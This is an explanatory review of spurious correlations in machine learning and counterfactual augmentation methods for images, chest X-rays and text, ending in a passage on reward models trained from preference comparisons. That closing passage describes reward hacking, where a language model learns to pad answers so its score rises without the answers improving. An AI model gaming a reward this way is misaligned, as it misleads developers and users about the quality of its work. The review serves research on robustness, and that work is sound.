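Plumb and colleagues still consider SPIRE-EM an improvement because of two results that don't depend on the edited images. The average hallucination gap shrank by 39.0%, which is reasonable evidence. Average precision on the original mix rose from 78.3% to 78.8%, but this change had a standard deviation of 4.9 points over eight trials, so it adds little evidence. Feature Splitting shrank both gaps more than SPIRE-EM did, but it lowered balanced average precision to 68.0%.

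*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* also replaces human outlines with a model, here a small detector that learns to find the object. On Spurious Vehicles, whose four classes and four settings make 16 groups, most standard methods failed almost completely. The only earlier method that did well used exact outlines. The detector matched that method's overall accuracy and came close to its accuracy in the worst group. The images are synthetic, though, which may make the vehicles easier to find.

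### Editing the representation instead of the image

SPIRE-R changes the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer instead of editing pixels, and it needs only a yes-or-no label for whether each photo contains a person. Plumb and colleagues first train a linear classifier to predict from this list whether a person is present. If r is the list, the classifier's score is w·r + b, and a higher score means a person is more likely. To "remove" a person, SPIRE-R repeatedly subtracts 0.1w from r until the classifier's probability of a person is at most 0.01%. To "add" one, it repeatedly adds 0.1w until the probability reaches 99.99%. The racket label stays the same in both cases.

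Plumb and colleagues compared the methods on the racket pattern, averaging eight trials:

| | Average precision, original mix | Balanced average precision | Change in average recall gap | Change in average hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.9% | 79.9% | – | – |
| SPIRE | 92.9% | 80.5% | −31.3% | −27.3% |
| SPIRE-R | 94.0% | 81.0% | −9.1% | −44.9% |
| Feature Splitting | 92.9% | 80.7% | −10.4% | −22.3% |

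SPIRE-R has the highest balanced average precision, but its gain of 1.1 points had a standard deviation of 1.7 across trials. SPIRE gained 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3. These results don't show that either method is better. The difference in the recall gap is clearer, since SPIRE-R barely reduced the gap even though the racket model's main failure was missing rackets when no person was present.

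In principle, this approach could work for any type of data, because a network that reads text, sound or tables also produces an internal list of numbers. Zhou and colleagues' ICDA, which shifts such lists towards other classes, has already produced results on online comments as well as photos. But there are several reasons for caution:

- The linear classifier learns anything that predicts a person, which may include the racket. Few of COCO's photos with people contain a racket, so rackets are not much help there. If rackets and people appeared together 90% of the time in a dataset with equal classes, "removing" the person could also remove evidence of the racket while the label stayed "racket".
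- Nobody can look at the edited numbers and check whether the racket is still there.
- SPIRE-R changes only the most obvious signal for the feature. Plumb and colleagues suggest removing all information about it as a more ambitious goal.
- Someone still has to name the feature and label it in every example.

### Deciding what else an edit should change

A generative model can edit attributes that have no outline, but it is often unclear which other attributes should change too. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, compresses the lungs and is more common in older people. If a generator adds an effusion to a chest X-ray, should it also make the lungs smaller or the patient older?

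Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared three kinds of edit. Deterministic edits keep the patient's age and lung volume fixed. Undirected edits change everything statistically associated with effusion, so age and lung volume may both change. Causal edits follow a diagram in which age affects effusion and both affect lung volume, so the lungs shrink but the patient's age stays the same.

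Ibrahim and colleagues used CheXpert, a dataset of about 187,000 chest X-rays, and selected training images so that effusion correlated with sex. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. For each approach, they trained a generator on the biased data and made one synthetic image per training image, with the proportions reversed. They then trained a classifier on the real and synthetic images together and tested it on unbiased data. They also varied the share of training images with labels from 100% to 1%.

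The table shows the average AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random X-ray with an effusion a higher score than a random one without. Guessing would give 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested synthetic images that were not edits of real ones.

| | Edited copies | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 79.79% | 80.65% |
| Undirected | 81.54% | 82.15% |
| Causal | 81.67% | 82.33% |

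Without synthetic images, the average was 78.90%. Knowing which variables go together added almost two points, but knowing the direction of cause and effect added less than 0.2.

These averages probably overstate how well the edits repaired the spurious pattern. The largest gain, from 78.3% to 87.2%, came from new images when only 1% of the data had labels and sex did not correlate with effusion. With every label available, the classifier reached 91.4% on unbiased training data and an average of 84.4% at bias levels of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Causal edits raised that average to 85.6%, recovering 1.2 of the 7 points lost. When sex and effusion were perfectly correlated, every method stayed between 51% and 53%, since the generator had no images of healthy women or sick men to learn from.

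The direction of cause and effect mattered more for side effects. When the generators changed effusion, the patient's apparent age shifted by an average of 9.7 years with undirected edits and 3.8 with causal ones. Undirected edits made healthy copies look younger, which strengthened the link between age and effusion. On X-rays from a second dataset, the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups was 8.7 points without augmentation, 7.7 with undirected edits, 6.7 with causal edits and 6.2 with deterministic edits.

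Causal edits depend on an accurate causal diagram. When Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the diagram's arrows in a separate test on coloured digits, the causal edits did as badly as the worse of the other two approaches in every comparison. They suggest using the simpler approaches when the diagram is uncertain. Based on the results for age, deterministic edits seem the safer of those two, though they lose some accuracy.

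### Continuous features

A continuous spurious feature is hard to balance because it has no natural groups to count. One common solution is to split the feature into two values. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) does this for microscope images divided into small patches. A patch is labelled tumour if it has even one tumour pixel. Tumour patches tend to be full of tissue, while many other patches are mostly empty background, so the amount of tissue helps predict the label.

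Asaad and colleagues defined "small tissue" as less than 10% of the patch in one analysis and less than 3% in another. The table shows worst-group accuracy with each definition:

| Training method and criterion for choosing the model | Cut at 10% | Cut at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, chosen by average accuracy over the two classes | 63.75% | 48.94% |
| Ordinary training, chosen by worst-group accuracy | 73.54% | 69.46% |
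| GERNE, chosen by worst-group accuracy | 80.93% | 76.40% |

The cut was not used to train or choose the models in the first row, and their class-averaged accuracy is about 93.5% in both columns. Moving the cut alone therefore changed the apparent size of the problem by about 15 points.

GERNE reweights the data instead of editing it. At each training step, it draws one batch with the dataset's usual correlation and another that is more balanced. It then updates the network along the balanced batch's gradient, extrapolated further away from the other batch's gradient. This raised worst-group accuracy by about 7 points with either cut, but lowered class-averaged accuracy by 1.4 points with the cut at 10% and by 4.3 points with the cut at 3%.

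Reducing the amount of tissue to two values can hide much of its correlation with the label, as binning can for ages. With a cut at 10%, patches with 20% and 80% tissue both count as "large", so the amount of tissue may still predict the label after the groups are balanced.

Poor accuracy on patches with little tissue is also ambiguous. The model may be relying on the amount of tissue, or the tumour may be hard to see, since a patch with 3% tissue can't contain more than 3% tumour. To help separate these explanations, one could add healthy tissue to patches without a tumour and check whether the model starts to predict one. Asaad and colleagues suggest future work on methods that handle continuous features without cutting them.

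The cut is unnecessary if edits can set the feature to any value. Each edited copy can then get a value drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of the copy's label, which makes the feature and the label independent among the copies. Adding one such copy per original halves the correlation, and replacing the originals with the copies removes it. This would suit brightness, or blur in photos that start out sharp. It would work less well for tissue, because removing tissue from a tumour patch might remove the tumour.

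### Several features at once

With n binary spurious features and a binary label, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups. The table below shows how quickly this becomes a problem. It uses SPIRE's minimum of 30 test photos per group and assumes classes of equal size and features that each independently agree with the label 95% of the time. The largest group contains 0.95ⁿ of its class, so enlarging all 2ⁿ groups in the class to that size takes 1.9ⁿ − 1 edits per original photo.

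| Spurious features | Groups | Test photos needed | Edits per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 120 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 240 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 64 | 1,920 | 24 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 61,440 | 612 |

UrbanCars is a benchmark with two spurious features. Its composite images show urban or country cars, each with a background and another object that usually match the type of car. According to *GRIT* (2025), the 4,000 training images of each car type include 3,610 in which both features match, 190 in which only the object matches, 190 in which only the background matches, and 10 in which neither matches. With a third feature of the same kind, the group in which nothing matches would contain half an image on average.

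As an alternative to filling every group, *GRIT* uses pairs of images that differ only in the background or only in the object, so the number of kinds of edit grows with n rather than 2ⁿ. The pairs show which changes the model should ignore, without adding labelled examples. Another option is to replace every original with one copy in which all the features get random values. The number of copies then doesn't grow with the number of features, but no natural photos remain, and testing every group still takes a lot of resources.

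SPIRE can fail even earlier, at the identification step. Suppose a model detects forks using tables and plates, and either one is enough for it to predict "fork". Removing only one then doesn't change the prediction, so SPIRE's count doesn't reveal the pattern. Plumb and colleagues suggest removing two objects together, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

Reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature can increase its reliance on others, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found on UrbanCars and ImageNet in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen in a simple linear model whose features are independent within each class. A feature that agrees with the label with probability u in training has weight log(u/(1 − u)). The model is right if the weights of the features that point to the correct label add up to more than the weights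 of the others. Edits that randomise a feature reduce its weight to zero.

For example, suppose the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.2. The background and the other object each agree 95% of the time, which gives each a weight of 2.9. The table shows the totals for cars whose core feature points to the correct label.

| | No edits | Object randomised | Both randomised |
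|---|---|---|---|
| Background misleading, object matches | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both misleading | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

Randomising the object makes the model fail on cars with a misleading background, because the matching object had been cancelling out the background. The worst case still improves, from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that covering more features with edits never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, though individual groups can get worse. The theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of accuracy changes on simulated data. Alavi reports the same pattern in deep networks on synthetic and real images.

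Augmentation does not always need to cover every spurious feature. If the core feature agreed with the label 99% of the time, its weight would be 4.6, more than the weight of either spurious feature but less than their sum, so randomising one spurious feature would be enough.

However, partial coverage reduces the share of bad edits that can be tolerated. An automatic check may accept an edit that changed the core feature, which makes the old label wrong. In the example with a core feature at 99%, Alavi's formula allows up to about 4% of accepted edits to be wrong if one spurious feature remains, and up to 50% if none does. The tolerance can be even lower for data without noise. In one simulation, a single wrong edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had learned to fit it, though regularisation restored some tolerance.

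### Relations between objects

A model might detect a racket only when a person is close enough to hold it. Identifying this pattern is the first step that fails, because removing the person also removes their nearness to the racket, so a changed prediction doesn't show whether the model relied on the person's presence or position. A better test would move the person away from the racket and compare the result with an equally large move that keeps the same distance between them.

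Moving a person leaves a filled-in gap and a pasted figure whether the person ends up closer to the racket or further from it, so these artifacts don't indicate the new distance. Balancing distance is harder because it is continuous and undefined in photos without a racket. Edits can add more rackets that are far from people, but they can't make that distance equally common in photos with and without rackets.

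### Features nobody has named

SPIRE cannot edit or balance a feature that nobody has named. People often look for such features by studying explanations of a model's predictions. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this approach with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they checked that adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

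The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions highlight the pixels that matter, concept scores measure the influence of concepts that the user chooses, and training-point rankings list the most influential training examples. The first two revealed tags and stripes if the tester already knew what to look for, but were less effective for blur even then. None of the three reliably revealed a signal the tester didn't know about. Feature attributions also highlighted tags in models that did not use them.

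Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who didn't know about the possible signals gave the unreliable models a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. Among people who did know, only those shown concept scores rejected the models, giving them a median rating of 2.

Newer methods try to suggest possible features automatically. *SPELUNKA* (2026) has one model write captions for a set of images and another extract the things the captions mention. It merges synonyms such as "tv" and "television", labels each thing as present or absent in every image, and tests which ones a vision-language model associates with a target. This produces the binary labels SPIRE needs, without human annotation. But it can only find things mentioned in the captions, which are unlikely to include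 a slightly blurred background or the strength of a scanner's magnet.

*S²COPE* (2026) also describes image features in words. On a version of ISIC with 29,967 images, it produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" without any information about the stickers. Removing the images it linked to stickers and retraining a classifier reduced the error rate on malignant images with an inserted sticker, but only from 74.9% to 59.9%. The filtering was not fully automatic, because sticker labels helped determine which concepts to filter out.

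Other methods look inside the model:

- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces how concepts inside an image model influence one another. It found that the model used graffiti to recognise freight cars and bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had already reported.
- *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for internal features shared by examples of different classes that the model assigns to the same class. It then retrains the classifier to rely on them less, without group labels.
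- *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes small pieces of an image's representation one at a time and checks whether the important ones lie outside the object. It doesn't need the feature's name, but it does need the object's location.

For text, *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for attributes that correlate with a label, then tests which of them the classifier uses. Because it starts with correlations, this method would miss patterns like the one between toothbrushes and people.

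Alavi's MD-PEEL instead starts by comparing, for each class, the examples that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong with those it classifies most confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses about the context. MD-PEEL then edits each suspected feature and measures how much the model's score changes. To check that the feature matters, it also makes a similar but irrelevant edit, such as replacing a background with another of the same type.

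Given a library of edits known to suit the benchmarks, MD-PEEL selected the right ones and, on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, beat methods that used group labels. When it had to generate its own edits, it improved on ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than exact edits. So editing can limit the method's performance even when the hypotheses are good.

The training data alone cannot always show which pattern is spurious. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, imagine a dataset that contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The background is spurious if the task is to classify birds, and the birds are spurious if the task is to classify backgrounds, but the images and numerical labels are the same in both cases.

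Their method therefore takes as input the general category that matters, here "bird", instead of the spurious feature. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to locate the bird, and trains the classifier to separate features of the bird from everything else. It adds no counterfactual examples and needs no group labels, even if some groups are missing from training. It protects less against spurious features of the bird itself, such as its colour. To reduce that risk, it encourages the classifier to rely on many features of the bird.

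## Text: counterfactual rewrites of sentences

*Counterfactually augmented data* for text also relies on people identifying the features that matter rather than the ones that mislead. A person rewrites a text just enough to change its correct label, and both versions go into the training data. The editor changes the core feature and leaves the rest alone, so nobody has to know which of the remaining words are spurious features. Plumb and colleagues, by contrast, had to know that people were a spurious feature in photos of rackets before they could remove them.

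### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to rewrite positive IMDb film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive. Each rewrite had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Workers replaced adjectives, inserted qualifiers, raised a rating from 3 stars to 8, or put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. They spent about five minutes on each review and earned 65 cents for it. The dataset has 2,440 reviews, each with one rewrite.

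Suppose 90 of 100 horror reviews are negative and 10 are positive. Rewriting each review once to flip its label adds 90 positive and 10 negative reviews, which makes 100 of each, all still containing the word "horror". The same happens with "romantic", a director's name and any combination of words that the editors don't change. Filling groups one by one becomes impractical after a few spurious features, but a single rewrite per review makes the label independent of all the unedited features at once. With more than two classes, each text needs a rewrite into every other class.

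The artifact condition also holds, at least roughly. BERT, a pretrained language model, learned to tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the editing leaves traces. But half of the originals were positive, so half of the rewrites are too, and knowing that a review is a rewrite does not help predict its label.

The table shows accuracy on original and rewritten reviews for BERT and for a linear classifier that only weighs individual words.

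| Training reviews | Linear, originals | Linear, rewrites | BERT, originals | BERT, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewrites | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier trained only on original reviews did no better than guessing on the rewrites. It had given large weights to "horror" and "romantic", and to words like "script" and "minutes". Training on both originals and rewrites removed most of the weight from these words, but lowered accuracy on the originals by one or two points. BERT had much less of this problem even when trained only on originals.

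A model trained on rewrites has an advantage when it is tested on rewrites by the same workers, so text from other sources is a better test. Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Classifiers trained on a mix of originals and rewrites beat those trained on the same number of originals in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points.

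Their other task was *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should fail at this. But when trained on 500,000 pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset, it was right 69% of the time, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had used telltale wording for each label. Its accuracy was 60.2% when trained on 8,300 original pairs and 44.0% when trained on 8,300 pairs that included rewrites. Always choosing the most common label would give 34.7%. Workers had rewritten some premises while keeping the hypothesis, so the same hypothesis appeared with all three labels.

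### Why changing the core feature should work

A follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offers an explanation based on a small linear model. A hidden common cause affects both a core feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, but only x₁ affects the label. If x₁ is measured perfectly, linear regression gives x₂ no weight, since x₂ has nothing to add. Measurement error changes that. If all the coefficients and other variances in the model equal 1 and the measurement error has variance v, the two weights are

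3 / (3 + 2v) for x₁ and v / (3 + 2v) for x₂.

With no error, these are 1 and 0. When v is 3, both are one third. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited text faces a similar problem, because its internal representation captures the meaning of a review imperfectly.

Rewriting a sentence sets x₁ directly, which removes its dependence on the common cause. x₂ then carries no information about the label, however badly the model measures x₁. The result is the same if the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the choice of words.

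Replacing words with random ones before training also tests this model. If the words that editors changed are the core feature, replacing them should push a classifier towards spurious features and lower its accuracy most on data from other sources. Replacing the other words should lower accuracy less there, or even raise it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for classifiers trained on film reviews.

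| Words replaced in training | Linear, film reviews | Linear, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words the editors changed | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All other words | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The first row isn't very informative, since deleting the words that express a verdict would hurt accuracy under almost any theory. The second row is more useful. The other words raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 10 points on film reviews and lowered it on Yelp, which is how spurious features should behave. They helped BERT on both datasets, so the theory's prediction holds for BERT only in relative terms. The pattern disappeared when Kaushik and colleagues used a network's attention or gradients, instead of people, to pick out the important words.

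They also tested whether people need to write the counterfactuals by comparing human rewrites with those from four style-transfer systems, which automatically convert positive text into negative text. They tested four classifiers on three outside datasets. Human rewrites beat an equal number of originals in all 12 comparisons. The automatic rewrites beat the originals in only 8 of 48 comparisons and never beat the human rewrites. However, these systems date from 2017 to 2020, and current language models write far better text.

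### When the edit leaves part of the meaning alone

Other early results were less encouraging. One group found no benefit from rewrites on language inference, and another found a benefit on question answering only if a rewrite costs much less than a new example. Joshi and He (2021) set out to explain these results in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*.

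Their explanation is that there is often more than one way to change a label. For example, the premise might be that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" in the hypothesis produces a contradiction. If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same while the label flips, just as a spurious feature would. A model trained on these pairs learns to ignore numbers.

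Joshi and He formalise this with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ_r, the spurious features follow one with mean yμ_s, and all variances are 1. A linear model w·x fitted by least squares solves

Cov(x, x) w = Cov(x, y).

Without rewrites, the core and spurious features play the same role in this equation. If μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, the solution gives weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. A robust model, which ignores the spurious features, would have weights μ_r/2 and 0.

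A complete edit shifts all the core features by −2yμ_r, which moves them to the opposite class's average. Each value of the spurious features now appears once with y and once with −y, so their covariance with the label is zero. Their covariance with the core features is also zero. The equation then gives exactly the robust model, even though nobody has identified the spurious features.

An incomplete edit shifts only one part of the core features, the part with mean yμ₁, and leaves the rest unchanged. The unedited part then appears with both labels, as the spurious features do, and both get zero weight in the equation. The edited part gets weights μ₁/(1 + m), where m is the squared length of μ₁ and represents the edited share of the core signal.

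Whether this is better or worse than no augmentation depends on m. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the robust model's predictions, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. For the unaugmented model this is 1/6. They state that incomplete edits do worse when m is below about 0.767, but the proof in their appendix omits the correlation between the edited and unedited core features, which both still follow the label in the test data. With that term included, the error is

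(1 − m) / (2(1 + m)),

which exceeds 1/6 when m is below 0.5. Incomplete edits therefore do harm if they cover less than half of the core signal, not less than about three quarters.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the problem "myopia" and compare the models by the angle between each classifier's weights and the robust classifier's. By their formula, augmentation gives the smaller angle when the ratio of unedited to edited core signal is smaller than the ratio of spurious to core signal. The second ratio is 1 in Joshi and He's example, so the edited part again has to be more than half of the core signal.

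The threshold also depends on how the data change. If the spurious correlation reverses in the test data instead of disappearing, the unaugmented model's error rises to 7/18. Incomplete edits then do worse than no augmentation only when m is below 0.125, so even narrow edits may be worthwhile.

Human editors change different parts of the same text. When two workers rewrote the same film review for Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. One rewrite therefore covers a small part of what could have changed the label, but a large and varied set of rewrites may cover most of it.

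### Training on one kind of edit

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the language-inference rewrites by type of edit and trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 rewrites, and the comparison set had 1,400 original pairs. The table shows accuracy on each type, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Quantifiers | Negation | Deletions |
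|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| With word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| With insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| With phrase swaps | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions gave 79.3% accuracy on insertions but 55.0% on negation, 14 points below training on the original sentences. Training on word swaps improved accuracy only on word swaps. Training on phrase swaps carried over better to other types of change, probably because replacing a phrase can include many of them.

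These results are weaker than they look. The negation test has only 80 examples, so the 14 points represent about 11 examples. Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the training data. Insertions still did harm, with models trained on them scoring 57.8% on negation against 66.8% for models trained on originals, but word swaps and phrase swaps now beat the originals on all six types of edit. With 7,000 training examples, 700 of them rewrites, insertions no longer did harm on negation, and both models scored 77.3%. Narrow edits therefore do harm mainly when rewrites make up a large part of a small dataset.

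Question answering gave better results. BoolQ is a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and Joshi and He replaced 683 of its 9,427 training examples with rewrites of a single type. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on all five types of edit they tested, including from 65.8% to 77.4% on word swaps and from 61.0% to 70.8% on quantifiers. Training on negation lowered accuracy by two or three points on word swaps and phrase swaps but raised it on the other types. Under the incomplete-edit argument, accuracy should fall on every type left out of the training data. It often rose instead, so the model must have learned something more general from the rewrites, perhaps to attend more closely to the question.

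Joshi and He then tested models on MNLI, a language-inference dataset that draws on many more kinds of text. With the size of the training set fixed, accuracy rose as they included more types of edit. But rewrites helped only up to about 2,000 examples; beyond that, the same number of original examples gave higher accuracy. Rewrites also raised BERT's accuracy only from 59.7% to 60.2%, and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Training that concentrates on a few core features does more harm to a model that already learned to use many of them in pretraining.

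### Rewrites that strengthen a bias

One rewrite per text balances only the features that editors leave unchanged. If editors tend to use the same words to produce a particular label, those words become better predictors of it.

Joshi and He found this with negation. Most original SNLI hypotheses containing "no" or "not" are contradictions, and adding the rewrites raised that proportion. On a stress test that appends the meaningless phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, a model trained with the rewrites scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on originals. On MNLI hypotheses that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, the two models scored 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.

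When nearly all the words in a hypothesis also occur in the premise, the label is usually entailment. This word-overlap cue was also stronger in the rewrites. A test built to expose the bias couldn't show whether the stronger cue made the model worse, because both models scored below 10%.

In SPIRE's terms, "not" acts like a grey box that appears mostly in photos with one label. One remedy is to count the words that editors insert for each label and ask for different edits when a word is inserted too often for one label. Another is to add "not" to some hypotheses without changing the label. Both remedies require someone to notice the word first, which gives up part of the method's advantage.

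### More varied edits and extra constraints

Minimal edits make it easy to see what changed, but they encourage small substitutions. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to make larger changes, so the new review resembles the original without following it word for word. For sentiment classification, training on these looser rewrites sometimes worked better than training on human-written ones. Larger edits can cover more of the core features, but they are also more likely to change spurious ones, which are then no longer exactly balanced.

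Others have kept the rewrites and changed the training. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, had already added a training objective that uses the pairing of each example with its counterfactual, which ordinary training ignores. Fan and colleagues add two penalties:

- One treats originals and rewrites as separate datasets and penalises the network if the same final classifier is not optimal for both.
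- The other compares each original with its rewrite. It takes the part of the network's internal representation that has no effect on the prediction and penalises any difference between the two.

The first penalty is supposed to recover the core features that editors left unchanged, but under the linear model, there is little reason to expect this. An unedited core feature appears with one label in the originals and the opposite label in the rewrites, as a spurious feature does, so a penalty that favours features with a stable relationship to the label should reject both.

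The two penalties together improved accuracy on data from other sources. With human rewrites, RoBERTa's average rose from 91.6% to 93.0% on sentiment and from 71.0% to 72.7% on language inference. The largest gains came with automatic rewrites, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.5% with one set and from 83.8% to 88.8% with another. But RoBERTa trained on the originals alone scored 90.3%, so the penalties recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the automatic rewrites.

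In their error analysis, Fan and colleagues found that models trained on human rewrites had trouble with sentences whose structure matters, such as "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". A model trained on originals gave this sentence a 99% probability of being positive, while one trained with rewrites leaned slightly towards negative. Minimal edits change words much more often than sentence structure, so this looks like a real case where training made a model rely too little on a core feature.

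Some of the apparent benefit of rewriting comes from having more data. In *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, a shorter version of the work, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) conclude that rewrites do not always beat the same amount of unaugmented text.

### Rewrites by current language models

Large language models can rewrite texts cheaply, so nobody has to be paid for five minutes' work on each one, but the edits are not necessarily varied. *SALAD* (2025), for example, identifies the parts of speech that most affect a classifier's accuracy, then gives a language model the words of those types and asks for small changes. This helps to keep the edits on core features, but it also directs them all towards the same few kinds of word. For language inference, *SALAD* rewrites entailments as contradictions and vice versa, but omits the neutral class.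 Wording typical of neutral pairs therefore remains as informative about the label as before.

*iFlip* (2026) has a language model repeatedly revise its rewrite in response to feedback. Its rewrites changed the label more often than those from the compared methods, but took much longer to produce. A higher success rate means less wasted text, but is little evidence that the rewrites will train a better classifier.

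The evidence on classifiers is mixed. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained models on rewrites that a language model had generated in several languages, then tested them on counterfactuals written by people. On SIB200, the topic-classification dataset, robustness generally improved across the languages. This test is more demanding than measuring accuracy on ordinary sentences, because the test rewrites came from different editors than the training rewrites.

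MACRO's rewrites may have helped so little because there was little left to gain on ordinary test sentences. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on the original texts had already raised accuracy, with relative gains of 5.4% on SIB200 and 56.9% on TAXI1500 over the same model without fine-tuning. This fits the older comparison between BERT and RoBERTa, in which the stronger model needed the rewrites less. Rewrites are therefore unlikely to raise a current large model's accuracy on ordinary test sentences by much.

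Larger models still rely on spurious features. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) studied six language models on two text-classification benchmarks and tried to remove this reliance without retraining. They return to label-preserving edits, which require someone to name the spurious feature. For example, if a model relies on gender when predicting occupations from biographies, a second language model writes a version of each biography for each gender, and the method averages the first model's predictions across the versions.

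As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the nurses in the training data are women, 10% of the non-nurses are, and the two classes are equally large. Suppose also that the job description in a biography, taken alone, implies an 80% chance that the person is a nurse. A model that has learned the training data perfectly would predict a 97% chance for the female version of the biography and 31% for the male version. The plain average of the two is 64%, whichever version was the original. This is below 80%, but Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights always ranks texts correctly, provided that the edits are perfect and that the job description and gender are independent within each class.

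Getting the probability right as well requires weighting each version by how common that gender was in training among people with the same job description. Here the weights would be 74% and 26%, which give the correct 80%. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version. This can fail if, for instance, one version reads less naturally, so they check unlabelled texts for signs of failure and use equal weights if they find any.

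The combined procedure beat other corrections applied at test time and often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data. It needs no labels and no access to the model's weights, but every prediction requires an edited text and a query for each value of the feature.

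## Preference data and reward models

Questions put to a chatbot rarely have a single correct answer, so developers collect comparisons. A person reads a question and two answers and marks one answer as better. A *reward model* learns from many such comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. Each label applies to a pair of answers, so a spurious feature is one that tends to differ between the better and the worse answer without making either one better.

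### How length becomes part of the score

Let r(x, y) be the score for answer y to question x. If people chose answer y⁺ over answer y⁻, the margin is

Δ = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The usual method, named after Bradley and Terry, treats σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) as the probability that y⁺ is better, and minimises the pairwise loss −log σ(Δ). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower.

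This loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both, such as the topic of the question, cancels out. Length, formatting and flattery can still affect the loss because they can differ between two answers to the same question. If the longer answer wins 70% of the comparisons, a reward model that used only length would minimize the loss by scoring the longer answer log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher. In a balanced dataset, the longer answer would win half the time and this bonus would be zero.

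Length is partly real evidence of quality, as a person in a photo is of a racket, because longer answers often contain more information. But padding an answer is easier than finding more facts, so a language model trained to raise its score may learn to pad, and length then stops indicating quality. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which the score rises but the answers don't improve. Training against a reward model searches for answers that are scored wrongly, whereas a photo classifier fails if its photos happen to change.

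### Crome's three kinds of pair

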